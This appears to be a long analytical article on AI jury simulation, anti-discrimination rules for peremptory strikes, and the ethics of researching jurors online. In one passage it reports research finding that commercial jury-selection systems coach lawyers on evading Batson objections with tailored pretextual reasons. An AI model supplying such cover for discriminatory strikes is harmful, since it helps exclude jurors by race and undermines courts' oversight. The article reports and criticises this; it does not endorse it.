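The software also assembled 10,000 different juries from its 100 jurors, and 23 percent of them split in the way closest to the human vote. If 58 of 100 jurors favour the defence, a random draw of twelve will split 7 to 5 for the defence a little under a quarter of the time. The 10,000 juries therefore add little information beyond how the 100 jurors voted, and they cannot show whether 100 real people would have voted the same way.

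The comparison was more informative about the reasons. The human jurors wanted to see surveillance video from the bar, doubted that the driver had really been drunk, and asked whether the operator of the other vehicle shared the blame. A lawyer could act on all three before trial. The simulation also ranked themes. For instance, jurors in it who thought the bar's warning signs were adequate were 35 percent more likely to favour the defence. Reeves and Yeykelis call such results "directional guidance", a more modest claim than predicting a verdict.

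### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Studies with many human participants show more clearly where the simulations fail. Harrington and Stillwell recruited about 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service and showed each one of four versions of a confession. In every version, a man on trial for robbery admitted the crime and implicated the other defendant more or less clearly. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find the other defendant guilty. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked them to predict that person's rating.

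GPT-4.1's average rating of the confession almost exactly matched the human average, while Claude's was 2.34 points too low and Gemini's was 0.81 points too high. All three models did worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4.1 missed the matching person's rating by 2.52 points on average, Gemini by 2.93 and Claude by 3.36. Ignoring the profiles and guessing the human average every time would have been more accurate, with an average miss of 2.03 points.

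That measure makes the models look a little worse than they are, since two real people with the same profile also differ. If ratings follow a bell curve, a model whose answers varied exactly as real people's do would still miss by about 2.9 points. The stronger evidence against the models is how little their answers varied. When the confession did not name the other defendant or clearly point to him, Claude's average rating was below 2 at every level of education, with little spread. The human averages were around 6, and people with the same education often disagreed.

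The models' explanations were unreliable too. In six answers, Claude justified a rating of 2 by mentioning the juror's higher education, but it gave nearly the same rating to jurors who had only finished high school. A lawyer who reads such an explanation might conclude that educated jurors will distrust the confession, when education made almost no difference to the ratings.

Harrington and Stillwell also found that GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 to all 46 Black jurors who saw the version naming the other defendant, which they describe as treating identity as a script. But it also gave a 9 to all 33 jurors with only a high school diploma and all 64 in one income band. The model seems to have given nearly everyone a 9, which would suggest that its ratings vary too little more than that it applied a racial stereotype.

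Two larger comparisons with surveys do find stereotyping. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and the World Values Survey. All four greatly overstated how well people's identity predicts their opinions, for nearly every question and group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured a similar effect. Real people's profiles accounted for about 19 percent of the total variation in their answers. The personas given to Gemini and GPT-5-mini produced variation equal to 62 and 47 percent of that total. Comparing one model with another would not reveal this error, because the models share it.

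The same study contains the best argument for simulated juries. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the average answer of people with a given profile (0.59 and 0.55) than one matched real person's answers did (0.44). A simulation can therefore be a reasonable first guess at what a type of person thinks on average. *Answering the persona, not the person* concludes that it should not be used to show how people within a group differ or to stand in for a particular individual. Products that imitate each seated juror depend on simulations standing in for individuals.

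Lack of variety among simulated jurors matters especially because one person can block a unanimous verdict. Suppose 10 percent of local people would never convict on the evidence. A randomly drawn jury of twelve would then include at least one of them 72 percent of the time. If the simulation pulled these people toward the average and showed only 2 percent holding out, the estimate would be 22 percent, and a prosecutor who relied on it would badly underestimate the risk of a hung jury.

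### Jurors who follow the rules too closely

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repeat a human mock-jury experiment about a sexual assault. The models read the same eight-page trial transcript, in versions that varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and how long the accuser had waited before reporting.

The models put the chance of guilt slightly higher than people had (about 64 against 59 out of 100) but convicted in only 21 percent of judgments, compared with 49 percent for the human jurors, so they seem to have applied a higher standard of proof. Their estimates of guilt also varied much less than people's. Both the models and the people were harsher towards White defendants and towards those with five accusers instead of one. But a long delay in reporting made the models more doubtful, while it had made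 little difference to people. A defence lawyer who built a closing argument around the delay because the simulation responded to it might find that it had little effect on real jurors.

A similar gap appears between the model and judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. Although the law treats sympathy as irrelevant, a sympathetic portrait of the defendant swayed the judges. It did not sway the model. Resisting sympathy may be a virtue in a judge, but a lawyer preparing for trial needs to know how people will respond, including to things they should ignore.

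Whether a simulated juror is swayed by sympathy depends on the model and the instructions, which the lawyer may never see. Wu's Gemini 3 Flash jurors, for example, often softened after an emotional statement.

In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school held a public mock trial in which students tried a robbery case before ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, with software turning the live testimony into text. The defendant, a Black 17-year-old, was accused of helping a robber by standing menacingly behind the victim. All three models voted to acquit, mainly on the ground that being present did not prove he had meant to help. The organiser, Joseph Kennedy, had been the defence lawyer in the real juvenile case the trial was based on. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), the judge in that case had convicted quickly and an appeal court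 had upheld the decision.

The models may have been fairer than the judge, who might have been influenced by the boy's race and size. But Kennedy thought a real trial would often end in a guilty verdict. If so, the simulation would have encouraged a defence lawyer to turn down a plea bargain the client should have accepted. One case, decided by a judge instead of a jury, cannot show how often this would happen.

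### When simulated jurors argue

When simulated jurors deliberate, the results depend heavily on how the developer sets up the discussion. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror slowly persuades the other eleven to acquit. Twelve copies of a model played the film's jurors and voted after every twelve turns of discussion. The program declared a hung jury if three votes in a row brought no change.

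Seventeen of the 18 runs ended that way, and the other ended in acquittal. In real juries, by contrast, the side that leads on the first ballot nearly always wins. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, even after an instruction to keep an open mind. With Llama-4-Scout, the same instruction raised the number of changes from two to six. Ersoz attributes the difference to GPT-4o's heavier training to be safe and consistent, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that. Both models are old, each setup ran only three times, and most of the jurors' scripts included a starting vote, which probably made the jurors less likely to change their votes.

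In North Carolina, by contrast, ChatGPT first leaned towards conviction and changed its position after discussion. *From Brainstorming to Juror?*, an article in a UNC law journal, reports that all three models kept asking whether the boy was merely present or an accomplice, and did not move on to other questions, such as whether he knew the people involved. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel after the trial, said that jurors rarely talk like lawyers making arguments and often draw on their own lives.

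On the seller's page, a simulated juror named Marcus moves three votes and turns a 6–6 tie into an 8–4 majority for the defence. The example gives a lawyer an argument worth trying, but no evidence that a real juror would make it or that the others would change their votes.

### Checking a product before relying on it

The sales page *The Best Way To Predict Jury Behavior* advertises "95% jury simulation accuracy". As with Courtroom's figure of more than 90 percent, a buyer needs to ask what the number measures, because a program could be good at picking the winning side but bad at predicting the size of the award.

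Commercial products have done worse in independent testing. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) compared several on two cases and found that their predictions differed widely from people's decisions, from one another and between runs of the same product, according to Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case?*. A model could learn general patterns and apply them to a new case, as the effect of multiple accusers in the sexual assault study suggests. The law firm therefore goes too far in arguing that a model has no basis for predicting most cases because nobody has written online about how jurors would react to them. But the lack of such writing is a reason to be suspicious of a fluent answer about an unusual case.

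InfoTrack advises lawyers to try a tool on a closed case first. A case that made the news is a poor choice because the verdict may be in the model's training data, and the model could repeat it instead of predicting it. Past mock juries are better, especially if the firm kept the individual votes and awards and never published them. Lawyers could run the simulation several times with more than one model, write down their own forecast before looking at the results, and see whether the forecast or the simulation came closer to what the human jurors decided.

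## Discrimination in jury selection when software recommends the strikes

A lawyer who strikes a potential juror because of a low score normally doesn't explain the strike to anyone. But if the other side objects that the strike was discriminatory, the judge has to determine why the lawyer made it. Software makes this harder because a program can sort people by race without any data on race, and the lawyer who follows it may never find out that it does so.

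### What makes a strike unlawful

The federal ban on strikes based on race, ethnicity or sex leaves some other discrimination legal. Courts have let lawyers strike prospective jurors for their age, marital status or socioeconomic position, as Herman explains in *Steve Herman Examines ABA's Formal Opinion on Discrimination in Jury Selection*. States can protect more groups. They can also limit or abolish peremptory strikes because the Constitution doesn't guarantee them, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Evolving Debate over Batson's Procedures for Peremptory Challenges*.

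The ban holds even if the prediction behind the strike is accurate. In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), the state sued a man on a mother's behalf for paternity and child support. It used nine of its ten strikes on men, and an all-female jury found against him. The state's lawyers argued that men might sympathise with the father and women with the mother. The Supreme Court said that some statistical support for a stereotype does not excuse striking people for their sex. The same rule would apply to strikes based on a developer's good data showing that women favour one side in a certain kind of case.

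### The three steps of *Batson*

The procedure for objecting to discriminatory strikes comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). James Batson, a Black man, stood trial in Kentucky before an all-white jury after the prosecutor struck all four Black people on the panel. Earlier law had in effect required a defendant to prove a pattern of discrimination across many trials. The Court let defendants rely on the strikes in their own trial. Later decisions extended the procedure to sex, to civil cases and to strikes by the defence.

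The objecting lawyer first points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as strikes that fall mostly on one group. The lawyer who made the strikes must then give a neutral reason for them. Finally, the judge decides whether the objector has proved purposeful discrimination, meaning that race or sex was a substantial part of the real motive. If so, the judge can put the juror back or start again with a new panel. An appeal court that finds a violation will normally order a new trial.

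Lawyers can easily give a neutral reason for a strike. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), where a prosecutor had cited a man's long hair and beard, the Supreme Court held that the reason need not be persuasive or even plausible at that stage. Most disputes therefore depend on whether the judge believes the lawyer.

Comparing the jurors a lawyer struck with those the lawyer kept is one of the best ways to expose a false reason for a strike. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man accused of four murders, six times. *Batson's Blind Spot* (Guo, 2026) reports that the same district attorney struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have removed over those trials. He asked Black prospective jurors an average of 29 questions each, and white jurors who were seated an average of one. The Supreme Court ruled for Flowers in 2019.

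Few objectors have evidence that strong. In the California appeals audited by the Death Penalty Clinic at Berkeley's law school, prosecutors had removed Black jurors in nearly 75 percent of cases, but the appeal courts found constitutional error in only 2.6 percent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The audit covered cases in which someone had objected and appealed, so the 75 percent figure overstates how often prosecutors strike Black jurors in trials generally. The 2.6 percent figure may partly reflect weak objections, but it also shows how rarely appeal courts overrule a trial judge who accepted the lawyer's explanation.

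A lawyer may strike a juror who seemed hostile without realizing that race shaped that impression. *Using a Court Rule to Address Implicit Bias in Jury Selection* argues that *Batson* cannot reach strikes of this kind. A lawyer who follows a software recommendation may not have formed any impression of the juror.

### A score without race data

Suppose a prosecutor uses a program that holds no data on race. Its developer surveyed local people about similar cases and found that residents of certain postcodes were more likely to acquit, so the program gives those residents lower scores. The panel has 30 people, six of them Black. The program flags four of the six Black people (67 percent) and six of the other 24 (25 percent). The prosecutor strikes the six people with the lowest scores, three of whom are Black. Black people therefore make up a fifth of the panel but receive half the strikes.

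The postcode in this example is a proxy for race, because it separates Black and white panel members fairly well in a segregated city. That alone doesn't explain why it predicts acquittal. Perhaps Black residents trust the police less wherever they live, and the postcode predicts acquittal only because it tracks race. Or perhaps a local scandal has turned everyone in the area against the police. To find out, a developer would have to collect data on race and compare Black and white respondents from the same postcode. A company that never collects this data can truthfully say that its program doesn't use race, but it can't know whether the program uses a substitute.

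If the defence objects, the three strikes might be enough to suggest discrimination, though judges differ on such small numbers. If they are enough, the prosecutor has to give a reason. "The program ranked them low" is a poor one, since *Batson* calls for a reasonably specific explanation and a ranking alone doesn't provide it. Saying that people in that area tend to distrust the prosecution would probably be enough. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a reason can be neutral even though it removes far more people of one ethnicity. Unequal effects can be evidence of a discriminatory motive, but do not prove it.

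At the last step, the defence would look for white people from the same postcodes whom the prosecutor had kept. There may be none, because the program lowered everyone's score there by the same amount. The prosecutor can also say truthfully that race never came up. The objection will probably fail unless other evidence shows that the prosecutor knew the postcode stood in for race and wanted to exclude people on that basis.

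An objection to a strike based on where a juror lives can succeed. In *United States v. Bishop* (1992), a federal appeal court rejected a strike against a Black woman that the prosecutor had justified by saying she lived in Compton, a largely Black and Latino city near Los Angeles. The prosecutor had told the court what people from Compton supposedly believe, so the judges could see the stereotype. A similar assumption is much harder to question when it is a weight inside a commercial program.

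Guo's research shows how a program differs from a biased human. Guo analysed strikes among the 2,282 prospective jurors with available voir dire records in the Mississippi district where Flowers stood trial. After adjusting for 120 factors, including the jurors' answers, Guo estimated that prosecutors struck Black jurors 37 percentage points more often than comparable white jurors. The gap was widest among people who knew the defendant or had a relative or friend accused of a crime. Prosecutors had a ready neutral reason to strike all of these people, but seem to have acted on it more often when the juror was Black. The records may omit things the prosecutors noticed, such as a juror's manner, but these would have to differ greatly between Black and white jurors to explain a gap of 37 points.

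A program that applied the same reasons for strikes to every juror would be fairer to individual Black jurors, but it could still exclude most of the Black people on a panel. It would also remove the inconsistent treatment that a *Batson* objection usually relies on as evidence.

Programs that use race directly are in a worse legal position. Lawyers and jury consultants who reviewed the Momus Analytics patent application for Vice warned that using some of its data might violate the constitutional ban on discriminatory strikes. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, said it would be a problem if the algorithm weighted race in a way that could decide the outcome. Even if Momus leaves race out, as it says it does, a postcode or surname could carry the same information.

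### Washington and California: how the strike looks from outside

Several states, including Washington, California and Connecticut, no longer require a judge to find that a lawyer meant to discriminate before refusing a strike. Washington's highest court adopted General Rule 37 in 2018. The rule, published as Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection*, requires a judge to refuse a strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor". The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious and institutional bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has kept people off juries.

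Under this rule, the postcode strikes would be hard to defend. The judge must consider whether the reason "might be disproportionately associated with a race or ethnicity", and 67 percent against 25 is a large difference. The judge must also consider whether the lawyer has used strikes disproportionately against one group, in this trial or in earlier ones. Living in a high-crime neighbourhood is a presumptively invalid reason, so the strikes would be even harder to defend if the marked-down postcodes had high crime rates. It would not help the prosecutor that the program had treated white residents in the same way.

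Washington's appeal courts enforce the rule strictly. In *State v. Bell*, the Washington Supreme Court held that appeal courts should look at the question afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge. In a decision published by FindLaw, the court held that the rule protects people of every race, so a defence lawyer whose software flagged mostly white people could face the same objection.

California's section 231.7, enacted through the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3070* (2020), covers more groups than Washington's rule. According to Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, it bars strikes based intentionally or unconsciously on race, ethnicity, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin or religious affiliation. The judge asks whether there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would view one of these as a factor in the strike.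 This requires more than a mere possibility but less than a 50 percent chance, which makes the test slightly harder to meet than Washington's "could" standard.

The postcode would matter even more in California, where the list of presumptively invalid reasons includes a person's neighbourhood, whatever its crime rate. Under the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), a lawyer can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person would see the reason as unrelated to race or another protected trait. The prosecutor in the example would have to explain the gap in flagging rates and would need the developer's help to do so.

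The prosecutor also could not avoid the problem by citing the score and leaving out the postcode. In *People v. Uriostegui*, a lawyer had justified a strike by citing a juror's "lack of life experience", which in fact rested on such things as the juror's lack of a job. The California appeal court held that a neutral label does not make a presumptively invalid reason acceptable unless the lawyer ties the reason to the juror's ability to be fair in that case. A juror score is the same kind of label, and a lawyer who doesn't know what went into it can't make that connection.

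The California section has covered criminal trials since 2022, and *New rules make peremptory challenges trickier (and pricier)* (Foiles, 2025) gives January 2026 as the start date for civil trials. *Senate Bill No. 645* (California Legislature, 2025) proposed amending the section, so lawyers need to check the version in force.

Frampton and Osowski (2024) write in *The End of Batson* that courts made many of these reforms through their power to set procedural rules, without waiting for legislation or new constitutional decisions. Arizona's abolition of peremptory strikes is one example. Halper and Kashner (2024) compared Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, with New Mexico before and after the change. The gap between the conviction rates of Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants fell by about 13 percentage points in Maricopa. That is a large effect for one reform in one county, and other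 places may not see the same. *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives* (2025) warns that abolition could also harm defendants of colour by taking away their power to remove hostile jurors, and considers ending the strikes for one side only.

### Opinion 517 and the lawyer's duty to ask

A lawyer who makes an unlawful strike can also lose the licence to practise. Model Rule 8.4(g) makes it misconduct for lawyers to discriminate in connection with legal work on any of eleven grounds, including race, sex, religion, age and socioeconomic status, if they know or reasonably should know that the conduct is discrimination. The rule permits "legitimate advice or advocacy", and under an official comment, a trial judge's finding of discriminatory strikes does not by itself establish a violation.

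These provisions left lawyers unsure how the rule applied to jury selection. The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed this uncertainty in Formal Opinion 517, issued on 9 July 2025. The committee had to settle when an unlawful strike is also misconduct, and whether a lawyer breaks the rule by making a strike that is discriminatory but legal (*ABA Committee releases new Formal Opinion on discrimination*, 2025).

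The committee reasoned that a strike cannot be legitimate advocacy if a court or legislature has made it illegal. A lawyer who knowingly violates *Batson* therefore also breaks Rule 8.4(g), even if a client ordered the strike. The comment about trial judges' rulings concerns only proof. A judge may have ruled within minutes, and the lawyer may have said little in order to protect a client's confidences. A disciplinary hearing has a higher burden of proof and gives the lawyer a chance to explain more fully, according to ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*.

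Lawful strikes are not misconduct, even when they are based on a trait the rule lists, such as age. A lawyer may strike older people because of their age where no other law forbids it. Spahn, a lawyer who summarises ethics opinions, contrasts this with a 2020 opinion in which the committee said that discrimination can be unethical without being unlawful. For jury selection, the committee chose not to go further than existing law. Blazejewski (2025), in *Navigating Jury Selection Ethics*, describes the aim as preserving the traditional scope of the strikes. The same recommendation from the same program can therefore be acceptable in one state and misconduct in another. A score that relies on income is an awkward case because income is a lawful ground for a strike in most places but also tracks race.

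The words "reasonably should know" matter most for software. The committee defines them by what a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer would find out. If a client or consultant proposes strikes that look discriminatory and offers innocent reasons, the lawyer must ask whether those reasons are sincere. If a program ranks jurors, the lawyer must check enough to gain "a general understanding of the methodology", according to the opinion as quoted in Ethics Alarms' *The ABA Doubles Down On An Unethical SCOTUS Ruling* (2025). Lawyers' broader duty to understand the AI tools they use thus applies to juror scores.

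The committee imagined a program that ranks jurors by race without the lawyer's knowledge and gives reasons that seem neutral. It thought that following the rankings could amount to purposeful discrimination under *Batson* even if the lawyer did not intend to discriminate. That makes sense if the developer chose to use race, because a human purpose is then behind the strike. It is less clear whose purpose would count if a language model had learned on its own to rank jurors with certain surnames lower.

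Where only *Batson* applies, a strike based on a juror's postcode is probably lawful, and if so, Opinion 517 permits it. In Washington and California, a judge would probably refuse the strike, but can do so without finding that anyone discriminated, so it is less clear that a lawyer who proposed it has committed misconduct.

Knowing in general how a program works may also not be enough to reveal a proxy for race. A lawyer could learn that it uses survey answers, postcodes and public records, and that it leaves out race, without learning that it flags Black people at more than twice the rate of others. The lawyer would learn more by running the program on past panels. If flags had nothing to do with race, a program that flagged ten people from the panel in the example would still flag at least four of the six Black members about one time in 13. The chance of seeing the same rates across three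 such panels combined would be about one in 750. The lawyer would need to know the race of the people on those panels, which many court records do not show.

### Objections to the opinion

Ethics Alarms, a legal ethics blog, argues that a lawyer's job in jury selection is to pick out people likely to be biased, and that a lawyer with good evidence that members of a group will lean against the client should be free to strike them. It would treat good-faith advocacy as a complete defence. This argument considers only the two parties, but the Supreme Court has also given excluded citizens a right to equal treatment, which a group-based strike violates whether or not the lawyer's forecast is right. Such forecasts also have little support, since group traits predict verdicts weakly and the lawyers in Zeisel and Diamond's experiment were poor at spotting hostile jurors.

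A more practical worry is that lawyers will become timid. *Proposed Changes to Rule 8.4* (2016), a letter sent to the ethics committee while it was drafting the rule, objected that lawyers would fear for their careers every time a judge might see a strike as discriminatory. Opinion 517 removes part of that fear by protecting lawful strikes and innocent mistakes. Lawyers who could have discovered a problem but did not look still have reason to fear, and software may make them easier to identify by leaving a record of what it recommended.

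*An Ethical Tribute Virtue Pays to Vice* argues that the rule is too lenient. To uphold a *Batson* objection, a judge must normally find that the lawyer discriminated on purpose, and the article questions why that finding should not be enough for discipline under a rule against discrimination. It attributes the official comment to practical concerns that *Batson* ignored when it presumed that lawyers act in good faith. If those concerns justify sparing lawyers from discipline, the article argues, they also weaken the case for the intent test, and it would be better to abolish peremptory strikes.

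The opinion also has limited reach because only some states have adopted Rule 8.4(g), and others have their own versions. The Daily Record (2025) discussed how the opinion applies to Maryland, whose rule covers lawyers who show bias "knowingly". A Maryland lawyer who never asked how a program worked might be safe from discipline where a lawyer under the Model Rule would not be.

### Tools that help lawyers around *Batson*

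In *Stacking the Deck*, Serra (2026) concluded that commercial jury selection platforms rely on neutral-looking factors that correlate with race. Postcodes stand in for ethnicity, surnames trigger discriminatory associations, and the way people write reflects class and culture. In tests, Serra also found that the systems advise users on how to get around *Batson* objections.

The coaching is the most troubling of these findings because it can help a lawyer who does intend to discriminate. A system that has read a juror's questionnaire and posts can quickly suggest a plausible reason that fits that juror and nobody else on the panel. Prosecutors in North Carolina had similar help in the 1990s from a training handout that listed ready-made justifications for strikes. The software offers more justifications and tailors them to the juror, though the fact that it will supply them doesn't show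 how many lawyers ask for them.

Serra argues that *Batson* becomes obsolete when lawyers delegate strikes to statistical models, since no court can detect a bias without discernible intent. That is too strong, because a judge can still reject an explanation the lawyer doesn't understand or a strike the lawyer admits was based on race. But Serra is right about the postcode example, in which everyone involved can answer honestly and the objection still fails.

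Serra wants courts to adopt objective standards based on the pattern of strikes instead of the lawyer's motive, similar to those Washington and California already use. Serra also wants judges to excuse more jurors for cause, so that lawyers have less need for peremptory strikes, and jury selection systems to undergo mandatory audits.

Serra does not propose a ban, and accepts that AI can give public defenders and small firms the kind of analysis that only wealthy litigants could once buy. According to the University of San Francisco's *New Voices at USF Law*, Serra spent years as a public defender in El Paso and has since worked on AI tools for law students. A public defender with a heavy caseload may have no time to research a panel, while the prosecutor's office may have police and court records on many of its members. A defender who used a cheap program to catch up would be subject to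 the same rules on discrimination.

### Using software to expose discrimination

Similar technology can help lawyers who object to strikes. Effenberger and colleagues (2023) used language-analysis software to compare how lawyers questioned Black and white prospective jurors in 17 South Carolina death penalty cases, which included more than 26,000 questions. Black prospective jurors faced more explicit and graphic questions about methods of execution, according to JBHE's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Identify Biases in the Jury Selection Process* (2023).

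A prosecutor's questions can create the reason for a strike. A person who hears a vivid description of an execution is more likely to express doubts about the death penalty, and the prosecutor can then cite those doubts as a neutral reason for the strike. A judge listening to one juror at a time could easily miss differences in how jurors are questioned, while software can compare every question put to every juror.

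In six of the 17 cases, a judge had later ruled that the prosecutor unlawfully removed jurors because of race. By combining their measures, the researchers could tell these six from the other eleven. That is promising, but with so few cases and several measures, some combination might separate the two groups by luck. Applying the method to cases not used to develop it would be a better test. The researchers hoped for larger studies covering other kinds of trial. They suggested that lawyers could use the software on appeal or, because the analysis is almost instant, during the trial.

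The method suits the newer state rules especially well. Washington judges must consider whether a lawyer asked the struck juror significantly more questions than other jurors, or different ones. A defence lawyer with a live transcript could give the judge those counts within minutes.

The main obstacle has been getting the records. *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System* (2024) recounts that the investigation behind the Mississippi data took seven people almost a year. They took a scanner to each courthouse, found the trials in the docket books, and spent months copying details of jury selection from the files. The paper proposes using language models to extract these details, which would make such audits possible for many more counties. But a model that misread a juror's race or confused a strike with a removal for cause could create or hide a disparity in the data, so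 people would need to check a sample by hand.

An audit of this kind counts who was removed and doesn't require knowing a lawyer's motives or seeing a company's code, so it would work as well on strikes that software recommended. It might even work better, because a prosecutor's office that used one program in every trial would repeat the same error each time. In Washington and California, defense lawyers could present that record to a judge.

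## Researching jurors without contacting them

Lawyers usually research prospective jurors without telling them. The ethics rules allow this but forbid lawyers to communicate with jurors. Online, a lawyer can easily research and communicate at once, because some websites show people who has viewed their profiles.

### Looking, being noticed and asking

Model Rule 3.5(b) forbids a lawyer to communicate *ex parte* (without including the other side) with a juror or prospective juror during a case, unless a law or court order allows it. The American Bar Association's *Lawyer Reviewing Jurors' Internet Presence* (2014), better known as Formal Opinion 466, applies the rule to the internet. It covers three actions: reading what a juror has made public, reading it in a way that alerts the juror, and asking the juror for access to something private.

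Lawyers may read public material. The committee compared this to driving down a juror's street to see what the area is like. Asking for access, for instance by sending a friend request, breaks the rule because the lawyer is approaching the juror for information. The committee compared this to stopping the car and asking to look inside the house. Having a consultant send the request also breaks the rule.

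Bar associations disagree about automatic notices, such as a LinkedIn message telling a juror who has viewed their profile. The American Bar Association's committee decided that the website, not the lawyer, communicates with the juror, much as a neighbour might tell the juror about seeing the lawyer's car. New York's bar associations take a stricter view. The New York City Bar concluded in 2012 that a notice is a communication, and that it is prohibited if the lawyer knew the site would send it. The New York County Lawyers' Association worried that a juror who learned of the research might behave differently at trial. Colorado, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia side with the American Bar Association, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Selection 2.0* (2017).

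The comparison with a neighbour is weak, because a neighbour notices a car by chance, while a lawyer can find out beforehand which sites name their visitors. But a notice contains no argument about the case, and the committee sensibly suggested that judges make it less alarming by telling all jurors at the start that lawyers may look them up. A juror could still discover that one side had looked and the other apparently had not.

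### *Oracle v. Google* and the favourite book

Opinion 466 leaves judges free to set stricter limits. Bloomberg Law reports that about 26 percent of the federal judges surveyed in 2014 barred lawyers from using social media to research prospective jurors.

In 2016, Oracle and Google were about to try a copyright dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Both asked that prospective jurors fill in a two-page questionnaire, and wanted one or two extra days to read the answers. Judge William Alsup eventually realised that they wanted the jurors' names so that they could search for them online. He explained his objections in his *Order re Internet and Social Media Searches of Jurors*.

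Alsup feared that jurors who learned of the searches would feel entitled to look up the lawyers and the case, which he was about to forbid. He had no evidence that they would react this way. A search for "Oracle v. Google" returned nearly a million results, including commentary by writers the companies had paid. Opinion 466 describes a study in which about 8 percent of jurors admitted being tempted to discuss their case on social media but said the judge's instruction had stopped them. That suggests instructions work, but the study relied on self-reports and did not test how jurors would react to lawyers researching them.

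Alsup also worried that lawyers would use their research to make personal appeals to jurors. If a search showed that a juror's favourite book was *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a lawyer could build an argument about copyright around the novel to win that juror over. The judge would not notice because he had never seen the research. Alsup banned such appeals, whether or not the lawyer named the juror, though whether they are manipulative is a separate question.

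Finally, Alsup thought that jurors' privacy should give way only as far as needed to reveal bias or an unwillingness to follow instructions. He rejected the argument that people choose to make their profiles public, calling the use of privacy settings "more a matter of blind faith than conscious choice".

He still did not ban searches completely, because reporters and spectators could then have learned more about the jurors than the lawyers could. Instead, he asked the companies to agree to do no research. If they refused, each would have to tell the prospective jurors exactly what it planned to search, and the jurors would get a few minutes to change their privacy settings. Each side would also have to keep a record of everything it viewed. The companies agreed to do no research, so nobody tested these conditions.

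The record would also have mattered for personal appeals. A lawyer who quotes a juror's favourite novel may simply like the novel, and without a list of what the lawyer had read about the juror, neither the judge nor the opponent could tell whether the lawyer chose the quotation to appeal to that juror.

### Concealed bias and the duty to look

The best argument for researching jurors is that some of them hide things. In *Sluss v. Commonwealth* (2012), a criminal case, two jurors made false statements during voir dire about their relationships with the victim's mother. Both were her "friends" on Facebook, and one had denied having an account. Kentucky's highest court sent the case back for a hearing on whether the jurors had been honest and whether the truth would have justified removing them for cause.

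A lawyer who does not research jurors can also harm the client. In *Johnson v. McCullough* (2010), the Missouri Supreme Court told lawyers to check the state's online court records for prospective jurors' past lawsuits, or lose the right to object later. The same year, a New Jersey appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to stop a lawyer from looking up jurors merely because the lawyer had not told the other side in advance.

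The Kentucky case depended on a juror's friendship with the victim's family, and the Missouri case on an earlier lawsuit. Checking for such facts takes far less information than scoring a juror. Alsup, who gave no figures, thought that searches would help lawyers with their three peremptory strikes but would uncover a concealed reason for removal only "in a very rare case".

Research also exposes bias only if the lawyer who finds it discloses it, and a lawyer has little reason to reveal a friendship that helps the client. Opinion 466 requires lawyers to act when a juror's conduct is criminal or fraudulent, which might include lying under oath during voir dire, but the committee found the rules unclear about lesser misconduct. In New York, lawyers must promptly report improper conduct they discover through a juror's social media. Alsup would have required the same, whichever side the juror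 seemed to favour.

More than thirty million Americans are summoned for jury duty each year, according to Ressler (2024), who argues that damaging their privacy can harm the courts as well as them. A federal judge in Michigan raised a similar concern in *United States v. Norwood* (2014), where the defence objected to an anonymous jury because it wanted to monitor jurors' online accounts during the trial. The judge thought such monitoring would make people less willing to serve.

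For an undergraduate thesis, *Public Perceptions of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Voir Dire*, Snyder (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample and found that lawyers' use of AI made people think worse of the process, whatever their background or experience with AI. This does not show that anyone would avoid jury service because lawyers use AI.

### A LinkedIn view that cost $10,000

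Judge William Orrick, of the same federal court as Alsup, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lets lawyers research jurors without contacting them. His *Standing Order Regarding Juror Questionnaires and Social Media Research* (2023) treats any notice to a juror as contact, even if it is automatic and does not identify the visitor. Lawyers in his cases therefore may not use LinkedIn for juror research, or view temporary "stories" on sites that show the poster who has seen them. They may search paid databases that draw on public sources. Orrick also forbids watching a juror's home, neighbourhood or workplace in person, however briefly, including the drive down the street that the American Bar Association's committee used as its example of acceptable research.

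In October 2025, the camera company GoPro was defending a patent lawsuit. Its law firm, Alston & Bird, hired a jury consultant without mentioning the order, and the consultant hired an investigator who had never heard of it. The investigator looked up prospective jurors on LinkedIn. One of the firm's lawyers found out, told Orrick, gave the results to the other side and kept them from the colleague who was going to question the jurors.

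Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California fined the firm $10,000 in *Contour IP Holding, LLC v. GoPro, Inc.* (2025). He wrote that he had first considered a much larger penalty and that he might be "one of only a few judges" who treat LinkedIn notices as contact. He fined the firm for disobeying a court order and failing to supervise its consultants, and did not find that anyone had broken Rule 3.5. The same search would have been acceptable under Opinion 466 in a court without such an order.

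Orrick also said he would have considered the LinkedIn information public if not for the notices. An investigator who found the same job history in a paid database would have complied with the order. Orrick wrote strongly about privacy, but his rule mostly controls how lawyers get information and has little effect on how much they learn.

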